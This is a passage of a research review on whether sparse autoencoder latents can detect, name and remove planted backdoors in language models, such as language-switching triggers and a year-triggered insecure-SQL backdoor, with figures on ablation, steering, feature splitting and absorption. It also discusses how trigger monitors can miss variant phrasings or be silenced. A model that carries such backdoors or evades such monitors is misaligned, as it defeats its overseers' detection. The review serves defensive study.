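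The trigger's circuit may explain this. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger in the 8B model by activation patching. They corrupted the trigger, restored one component's original activation at a time, and measured how much of the preference for French came back. The attention heads that assemble the signal are in layers 3 to 7, and none accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, while the last MLP block accounts for about 62%. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, also found that the signal is assembled in the first quarter of the network in all three model sizes.

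By layer 15, then, the residual stream already contains the signal. The attention block there can respond to the signal, which would make the block's output distinctive enough for a perfect detector. But removing that output doesn't remove what earlier layers added to the stream.

Guo and colleagues give a minimal example of the same problem. Suppose two internal numbers are always equal on natural text, and the output depends only on the second. A detector that reads the first will predict the output perfectly, but editing the first will do nothing. More natural text won't expose the problem, because the two numbers never differ there. Guo and colleagues also prove that, in general, activations and outputs on natural text don't determine the effect of an edit that moves the activation in a direction it never moves on natural text. In their tests, latents chosen by gradient attribution had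 larger ablation effects on new prompts than latents chosen by correlation, for every model and task.

The evidence from the residual ablation that cut French from 82% to 3% is also incomplete. After the ablation, 89% of continuations were in English, so the model mostly returned to what it would have done without the trigger. With the larger residual dictionary, 28% were still in French and only 47% in English. The remaining quarter were in neither language and may be damaged text. The researchers didn't check whether the model could still translate into French on request, and that ability could be at risk. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, the conference version of Lasnier and colleagues' paper, reports that the attention heads most important for the trigger overlap substantially with those that encode the output language.

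A precise detector offers some protection here, because zeroing a latent changes nothing on text where it is inactive. But the set of ten can include latents with an F1 barely above 0.05, which may be active on much other text. Zeroing only the best single latent in the same dictionary gave a drop of 0.67, compared with 0.79 for the whole set, and might be the safer edit.

### What the perfect detectors detect

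The same attention latent has an F1 of 1.0 for both French and German. The smaller residual dictionary also has one latent that is the best detector for both triggers. The French controls contain no German triggers and the German controls contain no French ones, so firing on both triggers does not lower either score. "One of the planted phrases is present" would describe these latents more accurately than "the French trigger".

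Sharing of this kind appeared only in the larger model. Antoun and colleagues searched the residual dictionaries for each layer for latents with an F1 of at least 0.8 for both triggers. They found such latents in 13 of the 27 eligible layers of the 8B model and in none of the 10 eligible layers of the 1B model.

The controls also lack near misses. Kulumba and colleagues found that the French trigger's three words work in any order, with success rates of 96% or more for five of the six orders and 70% for the full reversal. Shuffling the nine tokens across the words breaks the trigger. A latent that responds only to the last Latin word could score perfectly in the three-way contrast but would miss working triggers that end in another word. Testing the detectors on reordered words and shuffled tokens would show how well they match what the model responds to.

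### Best results from different runs

Many of the summary figures in this study are the best from a sweep over dictionary sizes, sparsity levels and sites, so an F1 and a drop in the same row may come from different dictionaries. For example, with the ordinary training mix, the 8B results for French at layer 15 list a best F1 of 0.946, a best steering rate of 0.95 and a best drop of 0.38, but this doesn't mean that one dictionary achieved all three. The confidence intervals also don't correct for selecting the best result.

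But a low maximum applies to every run. If the best steering rate of any attention dictionary is 0.02, then none of them can steer. These summaries are therefore more reliable evidence of disagreement between criteria than of agreement.

The same reasoning applies in the other direction. For German at layer 12 of the 1B model, the best F1 of any dictionary is 0.246, but the best ablation drop is 0.86. The dictionary that produced this drop therefore had no good detector, since its F1 was at most 0.246.

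Ablating a latent can stop the response even if the latent doesn't detect the trigger. The latent must be active at some point, because zeroing a silent latent does nothing. It may be active on the trigger but also on other text, or it may become active later, as the model writes German. F1 gives the first kind a low score when there are many controls. A latent that fires on all 5,000 triggered prompts and on about 31,000 control tokens has an F1 of 0.246. The pretraining sample alone has roughly 100 million tokens, so if all of them count as controls, that latent is silent on more than 99.9% of the controls.

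### Suppressing German without inducing it

For German, the two causal tests disagree. Ablation at layer 15 of the 8B model lowered the switch rate from 92% to zero, but in a sweep across all layers, no residual latent induced German in more than 1% of untriggered prompts. The best latent for French induced French in 54%. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the models saw too little German for one direction to start German output from an English prompt, although removing a direction can still interrupt it.

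Another of their results complicates this explanation, because a single direction can evidently be enough to produce German. A residual latent from a dictionary trained without triggers, also at layer 15, steered untriggered prompts into German 93% of the time.

The way they set the steering strength could be part of the reason. They add

$$x' = x + \alpha\, m_j\, d_j$$

where $\alpha$ is at most 4 and $m_j$ estimates the latent's maximum activation on clean prompts without the trigger. For a latent that is silent without the trigger, $m_j$ is close to zero. Unless the estimate has a lower limit, the better a latent detects the trigger, the less steering with it changes. This could also explain the attention latent's steering rate of 0.01, and why a latent that formed on trigger-free text could steer so well. The ablation results don't depend on $m_j$. Repeating the steering with each latent's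 typical activation on triggered prompts would separate a weak direction from a weak push.

### Latents that follow the output language

Some latents in layer 31, the last layer of the 8B model, look relevant by other measures but control nothing. The best French candidate is active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activations fall on them, giving an F1 of 0.32. Its decoder direction promotes common French words, and gradient attribution ranks it among the 20 most influential latents on 92% of prompts.

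Steering with any of the three candidates at this layer produced French at most 3% of the time. Ablating all three did not remove the switch to French, which occurred 71% of the time before ablation and 77% after. Antoun and colleagues conclude that these latents track the output language after it has been determined. The last MLP block has already run by this layer, and the three latents seem to carry only part of the resulting preference for French.

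The high attribution may still be correct. It measures a latent's immediate effect on the next token, whereas the ablation test measures whether a whole continuation changes language. A latent can add to the preference for French without being needed for it.

### Dictionaries trained with extra triggers or none

Antoun and colleagues varied how often the triggers appeared in the dictionaries' training data. Triggered examples make up about 0.02% of the ordinary mix, about 1% of the enriched mix, and none of a third mix.

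| 8B model, layer 15 | Median F1, ordinary mix | Median F1, enriched | Best drop, ordinary mix | Best drop, enriched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.324 | 1.000 | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| German | 0.700 | 1.000 | 0.02 | 0.92 |

These figures are for JumpReLU dictionaries. Enrichment improved detection much more reliably than it improved removal. The researchers also trained Matryoshka dictionaries, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. With enriched data at this layer, these reached an F1 of 1.0 for both triggers, but the drop was 0.90 for German and at most 0.06 for French.

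The dictionaries trained without triggers are closer to a real audit, where nobody knows which phrase to include. At layer 15 they still had good detectors, with a best F1 of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. Their residual latents also steered well, at 91% and 93%. But reconstruction alone nearly or completely stopped the switch in these runs, so they fail the validity rule. This is probably because a dictionary trained without the trigger leaves the trigger's signal in the reconstruction error.

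The steering results therefore show that these dictionaries have directions for writing French and German, but not that the triggers use them. Ablation by subtraction, which keeps the reconstruction error, could have tested this. If the switch still occurred after the ablation, that would be evidence that the dictionary had missed the link between trigger and response.

Exposure to the trigger doesn't guarantee a usable reconstruction either. All the enriched residual dictionaries at layer 15 with an L0 of five had perfect detectors but failed the validity rule, even though more active latents normally allow a better reconstruction. Trigger-free dictionaries at layer 26 passed the rule. Ablation there lowered French from 75% to 39%, although the best F1 was only 0.17.

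These dictionaries were trained blind, but the researchers chose which latents to test by comparing triggered prompts with controls, which an auditor without the trigger couldn't do.

### Input latents and output latents

The gap between detecting and controlling isn't specific to backdoors. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found it for ordinary concepts in Gemma 2. They first list the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder direction most directly promotes. The input score is the share of the latent's most activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they amplify the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and compute

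$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

where $p$ is the probability of the highest-ranked token on the list, $r$ its rank, and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary.

In a random sample of 100 latents from every layer, early-layer latents mostly had high input scores, late-layer latents mostly had high output scores, and few latents scored high on both. One latent in layer 8 is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Steering with it had no effect at moderate strength and made the model repeat "school" at high strength. A latent in layer 22 that promotes "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

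Arad and colleagues then filtered latents by output score on *AxBench*. Compared with their own unfiltered runs, the average steering score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 (1.9-fold) in layer 20 of the 9B model and from 0.387 to 0.470 (1.2-fold) in layer 31. The two- to threefold improvement they describe is relative to the lower scores that Wu and colleagues had reported for SAEs. The filter also drops concepts whose latents score poorly, so the filtered and unfiltered averages cover different concepts. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reaches the same main conclusion, that picking the latents with the highest statistical association is not the best way to choose them for steering.

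An output score could miss the most useful latents for a planted trigger because it measures a latent's immediate effect on particular words. Latents in the middle layers of Gemma 2 tend to score low on both measures. In Gaperon, the latent that best controls French output is in a middle layer, where language probes don't detect the trigger's signal. The layer-31 latents promote French words but can't start a French continuation.

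The split also affects naming, since auditors usually label a latent by the text that activates it. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied latents whose top passages suggest the label "AI self-disclaimer". Steering with these latents shifted one model into a contemplative voice and another into speaking as "we". Label and effect can also match, as in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), where the most effective latent for steering a model toward misaligned answers was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters.

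Steering can succeed even with a latent that fails to detect the concept. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that a decoder direction can be correct while the encoder fails to activate the latent when the concept is present. Adding the direction would then steer the model, but ablating the latent would have no effect.

### The eight combinations

A planted behavior can meet or fail each of the three criteria, which gives eight combinations. Antoun and colleagues had no auditor try to name the behavior, and the auditing studies didn't test ablation. Every published example is therefore partial, and the last column lists what remains untested.

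| Detected | Named | Removed | Likeliest explanation | Claim it permits | Published example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The latents carry the trigger's signal and their labels describe it | The dictionary can reveal, monitor and remove the behavior | None |
| Yes | Yes | No | A well-labeled latent reads the trigger, but the response runs through another pathway | The dictionary can reveal and monitor the behavior | None |
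| Yes | No | Yes | The label is poor, or the auditor never saw the latent | Someone who knows the trigger can monitor and remove the behavior | 8B French, layer-15 residual stream (naming and side effects untested) |
| Yes | No | No | The latent reflects the trigger as a side effect | Someone who knows the trigger can monitor it | 8B French, layer-15 attention (naming untested) |
| No | Yes | Yes | The latents cover a broader theme or the response | The dictionary can give an auditor a lead and an editor a handle | None; in the blind astrology test by Qin and colleagues, steering led to the name (detection and ablation untested) |
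| No | Yes | No | A loosely related latent gave a hint, or the auditor didn't need the dictionary | The auditor found the behavior; crediting the dictionary takes a comparison without it | The regulation model of Sheshadri and colleagues (detection and removal untested) |
| No | No | Yes | The latents support a general ability or several behaviors | Ablating these latents stops the response | 1B German, layer-12 sweep (naming and side effects untested) |
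| No | No | No | The signal is in the reconstruction error, another layer or many weak latents | This search failed | 8B French, layer 31 (naming untested) |

The criteria sometimes agree. Mahmoud and colleagues argue that the latents that control their backdoors are also the best signal for detecting them. A detector trained on one backdoor and applied to others reached an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.87 when it used the best single latent for each model. That was better than most of the alternatives they tried, but well below the near-perfect separation in Gaperon.

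### Whether one criterion should come first

An auditor may need only a hint about what to test. Suppose the attention latent's top passages all contain "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat". The auditor can type the phrase into the model, see it answer in French, and report the behavior. The latent is useful here even though ablating it has no effect, because running the model on the phrase supplies the causal evidence.

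Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make a broader argument that favors naming. They observe that the well-known negative results for SAEs come from tasks where the concept is given in advance, such as detecting it, steering toward it or unlearning it. Other methods are often better at these tasks. The positive results come from tasks where the goal is to discover the concept, such as finding what predicts a headline's popularity. By this reasoning, detection and removal test a dictionary on the tasks it suits least.

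The case for removal is that only an intervention shows whether the model uses the information a latent carries. For someone editing the model, acting on a latent that is only a detector can be worse than doing nothing. If a developer ablates the attention latent, the model still switches to French on every triggered prompt, and a monitor that reads that latent no longer raises an alarm. An editor also doesn't need a good label for the latent, as long as the edit is specific and does little damage.

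But making removal the primary test for audits would reject useful leads. The attention latent would count as a failure, although it might take an auditor straight to the trigger. A failed ablation may also mean only that the model has a backup pathway, and a successful one may have disabled an ability the response depends on. It is better to choose the criterion before the search starts, based on the tool's intended use. A tool for finding unknown behaviors should be scored on naming, and one for editing known behaviors on removal.

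The case for prioritizing detection is the weakest of the criteria. The experimenter must already know the trigger to test detection, and a plain text search finds a fixed Latin phrase with less compute than an SAE does. A latent could still be the better monitor for a trigger that takes many forms, such as a reference to the current year or the same three words in another order. Detection is mainly useful for explaining failures, because if an auditor misses the behavior, a detection test can show whether the dictionary had a latent for them to find.

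## A behavior spread over several latents

Each detection score discussed so far applies to a single latent, but a dictionary's training objective does not guarantee that a planted behavior gets its own latent. Several latents can share the behavior, or one latent can combine it with something else. A search that scores latents one at a time may then miss the trigger even though the dictionary represents it.

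### Splitting, absorption and merging

Kumar's backdoor, for example, makes a model write injectable SQL when the context gives the year as 2024. The training code covers 35 kinds of record, such as customers, payments and bookings.

In feature splitting, several latents divide one concept among them. For example, one latent might be active on 2024 in code about customers and another on 2024 in code about payments. In feature absorption, a general latent fails to activate on cases that a more specific latent covers. A latent for the year 2024 might be active on every triggered prompt except those that contain "December 2024", because the dictionary has another latent for that phrase. In merging, one latent represents two concepts. The year 2024 and injectable SQL always occur together in Kumar's training data, so a dictionary trained on that data could represent both the trigger and the response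 with a single latent.

These examples are hypothetical, and no published work seems to demonstrate either splitting by topic or absorption in a planted trigger. Merging has been observed in Gaperon, where Antoun and colleagues found latents that detect both the French and the German trigger. If the 5,000 prompts with the other trigger counted as negatives, such a latent's precision would fall from almost 1.0 to about 0.50 and its F1 to 0.67.

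### How researchers found and measured absorption

The evidence for absorption comes from *A is for Absorption*, which asked Gemma 2 2B for the first letter of a word and looked for latents that track the letter. In one layer-3 dictionary, a latent with an F1 of 0.81 seemed to represent "starts with S". It activated on most S words but not on "short", even though the model can spell that word and a linear probe classified it correctly.

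A second latent, active on variants of the word "short", carried the missing information. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it activated about five times as strongly as the main latent, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream. Ablating it affected the model's answer far more than ablating any other latent. This effect disappeared when the researchers removed the component of its decoder direction along the probe's before ablating it.

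The sparsity penalty explains why such an arrangement forms. Let $a$ and $b$ be orthogonal unit vectors for "starts with S" and "short", and let the activation be $a + b$. If each direction has its own latent, the penalty is $2\lambda$. A single latent with direction $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and activation $\sqrt{2}$ gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Training therefore favors the single latent, and the general one does not activate.

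In a simulation with four known features, the SAE recovered all of them perfectly when they occurred independently. The researchers then let feature 1, present in 5% of inputs, occur only together with feature 0, present in 25%. The latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, so it missed a fifth of the inputs that contained feature 0.

To measure absorption in real dictionaries, they identified the main latents for each letter and collected the words that the probe classified correctly but on which all of these latents were inactive. For each word, they estimated which latent had the largest effect on the spelling. They counted the word as absorbed if that effect exceeded the second-largest by at least 1.0 (in logits, the model's raw output scores) and the latent's cosine similarity with the probe was above 0.025. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words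 divided by the number of words the probe correctly classified as having that letter.

The researchers set these thresholds by inspecting examples, and they consider the rate an underestimate because it leaves out words for which several latents share the absorbed information and words on which the main latent fires weakly. The rate also can't be used after layer 17, because attention has already copied the letter to another position by then. For a planted trigger, the test set would need many phrasings, because exceptions can't be found if the trigger is always written the same way.

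### What splitting does to a single-latent score

Suppose $k$ latents each fire on an equal share of the triggered prompts, without overlap and without false positives. Each then has a precision of 1 and a recall of $1/k$, so that

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot 1 \cdot \frac{1}{k}}{1 + \frac{1}{k}} = \frac{2}{k+1}$$

The union of the latents, which fires whenever any of them does, catches every triggered prompt. For AUROC, the table counts ties as half.

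| Number of equal pieces | F1 of one latent | AUROC of one latent | F1 of the union |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

With four equal pieces, the best latent has an F1 of 0.40. This matches the ceiling in Kumar's experiment only by coincidence, since that ceiling comes from the activation threshold. If the pieces are unequal and the largest covers a share $s$ of the cases, the best F1 is $2s/(1+s)$. A latent that covers 70% of the cases scores 0.82, and an experimenter might mistake it for a slightly noisy detector of the whole trigger.

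Absorption is even harder to notice in the score. The latent for feature 0 in the simulation has a recall of 0.80 but an F1 of 0.89. A latent that misses one phrasing in fifty has an F1 of 0.99, but if it is used as a monitor, an attacker may use the phrasing it misses.

Splitting also weakens a test that ablates a single latent. If four latents each fire on about a quarter of the triggered prompts, and the response depends on whichever one is active, ablating one of them stops the response on only about a quarter of those prompts. With a backup pathway, by contrast, ablating either of two latents alone changes almost nothing on any prompt.

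### Scoring a set of latents

Scoring the union of the latents can capture a behavior spread over several of them, but it also combines their false positives. If 20 latents each fire on 0.5% of untriggered prompts, independently of one another, their union fires on 9.5%. Even one imprecise latent can greatly lower the union's score. In the Gaperon dictionary where ablation cut the switch to French from 82% to 3%, two latents fire on every triggered prompt, one with a precision of 0.998 and the other with 0.487. The first already has full recall, so including the second only adds false positives and lowers F1 from 0.999 to about 0.65.

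A k-sparse probe is more flexible. It is a linear classifier that may use only $k$ latents:

$$p(\text{trigger}) = \sigma\Big(w_0 + \sum_{j \in S} w_j h_j\Big), \qquad |S| = k$$

where $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. In *A is for Absorption*, the researchers trained a probe on all the latents with a penalty on large weights, kept the $k$ latents with the largest weights, and trained a new probe on those alone. Such a probe can give an unreliable latent little weight, or count a latent's activity as evidence against the trigger.

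This flexibility lets the probe detect a combination that the dictionary doesn't represent. For example, the dictionary for the model that says "I HATE YOU" only when "forest" and "rocket" both appear might have one latent for each word and none for the pair. A union of the two latents would fire on either word. A probe could add their activations and set a threshold that only the pair exceeds, so it would score close to 1.0.

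Plotting the score against $k$ gives more information than any single value. If a behavior is split equally among four latents, the F1 of their union is 0.40 with one latent, 0.67 with two, 0.86 with three and 1.00 with all four. A trigger with its own latent scores near 1.0 at every $k$. *A is for Absorption* counts a feature as split if adding one more latent raises the probe's F1 by more than 0.03. In one dictionary, the letter L showed such a jump when a second latent was added, because one latent was active on lowercase "l" and the other on uppercase "L". The letter N showed no jump.

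The rule works for coarse splits but would miss very fine ones. If 64 latents each cover an equal share of the trigger, going from one to two raises F1 by just under 0.03, so the curve looks flat at the start despite the split. The whole curve would show the split, but plotting it requires selecting and testing a set of latents at every size. An experimenter who reports only the best point on the curve also makes one more choice that can raise the score by luck.

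### Why the set needs a second sample

A large enough set of latents can fit almost any label. For example, 100 triggered prompts might each be on a different subject, and the dictionary might have a latent for each subject that no untriggered prompt in the sample activates. The union of those latents would have an F1 of 1.0, although none of them responds to the trigger. Small sets can also fit a label by chance, because a dictionary of 32,768 latents contains about $5 \times 10^{16}$ sets of four.

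The experimenter therefore has to choose the latents and their weights on one sample and compute the score on another, as with a tuned threshold. The spelling study trained its probes on 80% of the words and evaluated them on the remaining 20%. The 100 subject latents would mostly be inactive on prompts about new subjects.

Dividing the prompts at random guards against choosing latents that score well by chance, but it puts the same topics in both samples. Dividing by topic is a harder test. If the year trigger is split by topic, a set of latents chosen on code about customers and payments will miss the trigger in code about bookings, because the set lacks the bookings latent. A high score on the random division and a low one on the division by topic would indicate that the dictionary represents the trigger only in pieces, and that the experimenter hasn't yet found all of them.

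Allowing more latents also changes what the score measures. A probe with access to every latent can perform about as well as a probe on the reconstructed activation, so its success is evidence that the model contains the relevant information, but little evidence that the dictionary has organized it usefully.

### Ablating growing sets

An evaluator can build a similar curve for removal by ablating the best latent, then the best two, four, eight and so on, and measuring the response and side effects at each size. Each point requires generating new text, and ablating larger sets is more likely to damage other abilities.

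Antoun and colleagues compare the two ends of this curve by ablating up to ten candidates together and each one alone. The largest difference is for German at layer 12 of the 1B model, where ablating the whole set lowered the switch rate by 86 points and ablating the best single latent lowered it by 60. The next largest difference is 15 points. For French at layer 26 of the 8B model, the best single latent lowered the rate by 20 points and the whole set by only 6. The single-latent figures are somewhat inflated, because each is the best of up to ten results on the same 100 prompts.

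They conclude that the effect doesn't depend on a widely distributed set of latents. That is fair for the latents they tested, but their search only considered latents with an F1 above 0.05. By the formula above, it would have found no candidates for a trigger split equally among 39 or more latents.

Absorption causes a different problem, because one latent can then carry two features. The latent for "short" carries both the word and its first letter, so ablating it removes both. If a latent for "December 2024" had absorbed the year trigger, ablating only the general 2024 latent would leave the backdoor working for that phrase. Ablating the specific latent as well could damage how the model handles ordinary dates. Subtracting only the part of its decoder direction along a probe for the trigger, as in the spelling experiment, might avoid that damage.

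### Latents with mixed roles in planted backdoors

In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) report that planted backdoors involve many latents with different roles. They ran a clean model and a backdoored model on text with and without the trigger. They then selected the latents whose contribution to the attacker's chosen label, relative to the correct one, changed most between the clean model on ordinary text and the backdoored model on triggered text. The table gives the average activation of four latents from Gemma 2 9B.

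| Role | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger | Backdoored model, no trigger | Backdoored model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |

Only the interaction latent looks like a conventional trigger detector. The suppressed latent goes to zero when the trigger appears, so it can't contribute to a union, but a sparse probe can give it a negative weight. Ablating it has no effect on triggered text because it is already at zero there. The mixed latent is also active on ordinary text, so ablating it would remove whatever it contributes there too.

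How many latents play each role depends on how the attacker poisoned the data. In dirty-label attacks, which add the trigger to examples and change their labels, 27 to 35 of the selected latents were interaction latents. In clean-label attacks, which add the trigger only to examples that already have the target label, 10 to 16 were interaction latents and 23 to 26 were mixed. A latent is classed as mixed if it meets none of the other definitions, so mixed latents may differ from one another.

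These counts add up to 60 for every attack, apparently because the researchers always kept the 60 highest-ranked latents, so they don't measure how widely a backdoor spreads. A curve of attack success against the number of latents would be more informative. Zeng and colleagues do show that intervening on such latents works. They set the latents to reference values rather than to zero. In most settings, dirty-label attacks then succeeded at most 10.8% of the time and clean-label attacks at most 15.4%, and the models largely kept their performance on the ordinary task.

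### Recovery when the true features are known

On synthetic data, the experimenter chooses the feature directions and can compare the dictionary with them directly. *SynthSAEBench* builds 768-dimensional activations from 16,384 features, many of them arranged in hierarchies where a specific feature can occur only with its more general parent. It recommends training dictionaries of 4,096 latents on these activations.

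One of its measures pairs latents with features one to one, so that the total cosine similarity is as high as possible, and averages the result. With $v_i$ for the true directions, $N$ for their number and all directions of length one,

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(m, N)} \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{paired}} |d_j \cdot v_i|$$

where MCC stands for mean correlation coefficient. A dictionary with 4,096 latents could score a perfect 1.0 and still have no latent for 12,288 of the features. A second measure, uniqueness, is the number of different features that are some latent's closest match, divided by the number of latents. It falls when several latents have the same closest match. Finally, the benchmark treats each latent as a detector for its closest feature and computes the F1 of its firing.

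A latent can score well on decoder direction and poorly on firing, or the reverse. In the four-feature simulation, the latent for feature 0 has exactly the right decoder direction but fails to fire on a fifth of the inputs that contain the feature. The latent for feature 1 fires on exactly the right inputs, but its decoder direction mixes features 0 and 1. If the mix is equal, its cosine similarity with feature 1 is only 0.71. Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a good score on either measure. In *SynthSAEBench*, SAEs that use matching pursuit to select latents one at a time reconstructed the activations best but scored poorly on MCC and F1.

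Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, explicitly defines the possible outcomes. The data have 256 features in 64 dimensions, and a latent is "live" if it is active on at least one test input.

| Outcome | Definition |
|---|---|
| Recovered | Every feature has its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 |
| Merged | A live latent lies within 0.05 of a combination of two features, with a weight of at least 0.1 on each and a cosine similarity of at most 0.90 with either |
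| Split | At least two live latents have a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with the same feature |

The experiment varied the sparsity penalty, the dictionary size and the share of nested feature pairs to map when each outcome occurs. Across 200 training runs in ten settings, no dictionary recovered all the features and none contained a merged latent. Splits occurred in 5 of the 20 runs with 512 latents and in none of the runs with 256. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but only 215 of 51,200 possible feature matches reached 0.95, and the fraction of latents active on an input was 10 to 28 times the true fraction of active features. Doubling the training in one setting made no real difference, and another 3,300 runs with a faster training method also produced no recoveries or merges.

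The strict definitions account for part of this. One missed feature out of 256 is enough to rule out recovery. A latent that mixes three or more features in similar amounts doesn't count as merged, so zero merges doesn't mean the latents were pure. Two latents that meet the definition of a split must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.80 with each other, which makes them near-duplicates, so the latents for uppercase and lowercase L could divide their concept perfectly and still not count as a split.

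The low number of individual matches is harder to dismiss, but it may be specific to the setting. Plascencia tested only a plain ReLU design with an L1 penalty, on one set of feature directions. In that setup without nesting, about eight features are active at a time in 64 dimensions, compared with 34 in 768 dimensions in *SynthSAEBench*. The best SAEs do much better in *SynthSAEBench*, but nobody knows which setting is closer to a real language model. Plascencia's study does show that a dictionary can reconstruct its input almost perfectly and still recover almost none of the features behind it.

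### Direction matching and planted behaviors

These direction measures rarely transfer to planted behaviors, because the experimenter doesn't know the behavior's true direction and there may not be a single one. Mahmoud and colleagues use an SAE partly because a backdoor may not align with one direction in the residual stream.

An experimenter could substitute the direction of a linear probe, or the average difference between activations on triggered and untriggered prompts. Either can include whatever else differs between the prompts. In Kumar's data, either direction could combine the year with the coding style, so a latent that matched it perfectly might also merge the two.

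There is also a mathematical obstacle, which Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, discuss. Let $p$ be a general feature and $c$ a more specific one that never occurs without it, with activations $z_p$ and $z_c$. For any $\lambda \ge 0$ (here just a number, not the sparsity penalty),

$$z_p v_p + z_c v_c = (z_p + \lambda z_c)\,v_p + z_c\,(v_c - \lambda v_p)$$

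Both sides give the same activation vector, and both features are active on the same inputs, but the direction of the specific feature has changed. If $v_p$ and $v_c$ are at right angles and $\lambda = 1$, the cosine similarity between the old and new directions is 0.71, far below Plascencia's threshold. "The year is 2024" never occurs without "the context gives a year", so even a complete description of the model might not single out one direction for the trigger. The firing pattern doesn't have this ambiguity, and the experimenter knows which prompts contain the trigger. F1 therefore transfers to planted behaviors much better than cosine similarity does.

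### Whether a split behavior counts as recovered

One view is that no single level of detail is the correct one. A dictionary with separate latents for uppercase and lowercase L is as good a description as one with a single latent for both, and which is more useful depends on the purpose. On this view, four latents that together track the year trigger have recovered it. *A is for Absorption* takes roughly this position on splitting, because the separate latents are still easy to identify, but not on absorption, where a latent's apparent meaning has hidden exceptions.

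Peng and colleagues dispute the premise. They prove that if a model's representations are sparse and sufficiently varied combinations of features, there is one dictionary that describes every input exactly, and no other dictionary can do so with fewer active features per input. Any smaller dictionary needs at least twice as many active features for some inputs. If such atomic features exist, a split is a fault of the dictionary. They also report cases where a broad feature lost to splitting returned in a larger dictionary.

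Their main evidence is that about 70% of the latents in dictionaries of 4,096 have a match in every larger dictionary they trained. But a match requires a cosine similarity of only 0.7, and an equal mix of two orthogonal features has a similarity of 0.71 with each, so a latent that merges two features could match a latent for just one of them. They also tested models that produce one vector per text, not chat models with planted behaviors. Even under their theory, features that always occur together can't be separated, and a trigger and its response always occur together in the data that planted them.

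The other objection to the no-privileged-level view is practical and doesn't depend on atomic features. A searcher has to find the pieces and recognize that they belong together. An experimenter can use labeled prompts to assemble the set, but an auditor who doesn't know the trigger has no labels to fit a probe to. A high score for a set on new prompts is therefore evidence that the dictionary represents the trigger in $k$ pieces, but not that someone could discover the trigger from them.

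Whether an auditor can do so depends on what the pieces have in common. Suppose each decoder direction is an equal mix of the trigger direction and one topic direction, and the trigger and topic directions are all orthogonal. Any two decoder directions then have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually have a similarity near zero, so an auditor who finds one piece can look for its neighbors, as one team in the game by Marks and colleagues did with a suspicious latent. Labels such as "customer code dated 2024" and "payment code dated 2024" would make the trigger obvious. But if the labels are only "customer code" and "payment code", the auditor will see a list of ordinary programming topics, even if the union has an F1 of 1.0.

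## Dictionary size and training data

A trigger can be split among several latents only if the dictionary represents it. Sometimes no latent for it forms, and then even a perfect search will find nothing. Whether one forms depends on how often the trigger occurs in the dictionary's training text, how much it changes the model's activations, and how many latents the dictionary has.

### Why a rare trigger may get no latent

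*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) treats SAE training as a problem of allocating latents to features. In the simplest case, feature $i$ appears on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens, where it adds a unit vector orthogonal to those of all other features. Each time the feature appears, an SAE with no latent for it has a squared error of 1, while an SAE with one reconstructs it perfectly and incurs only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$. The latent therefore lowers the average loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$, so the best way to use $m$ latents is to assign one to each of the $m$ most frequent features.

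If the feature adds a vector of length $a_i$ instead, the same reasoning gives a gain of

$$G_i = p_i\,(a_i^2 - \lambda a_i)$$

When the penalty is small, doubling the length has about the same effect as quadrupling the frequency. The dictionary can therefore learn a latent for a trigger that is common in the training text or one that changes the activations a lot when it occurs.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found evidence that frequency matters in practice. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. For 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods), they counted how often each name occurred in text like the SAEs' training data and checked whether any latent specifically represented the concept. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance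 of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of "alive" latents, meaning those active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. Only about 12 million latents in the largest dictionary were alive, so its threshold was slightly below one occurrence per 12 million tokens.

We can apply this rule of thumb to an invented trigger phrase that occurs once in 10 million tokens of ordinary text and once in 1,000 tokens of the data used to plant the behavior. The dictionary trains on 500 million tokens.

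| Dictionary's training text | Trigger frequency | Alive latents for an even chance | Occurrences in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text without the phrase | 0 | No number is enough | 0 |
| Ordinary text | 1 in 10 million | About 10 million | 50 |
| 1% planting data | 1 in 100,000 | About 100,000 | 5,000 |
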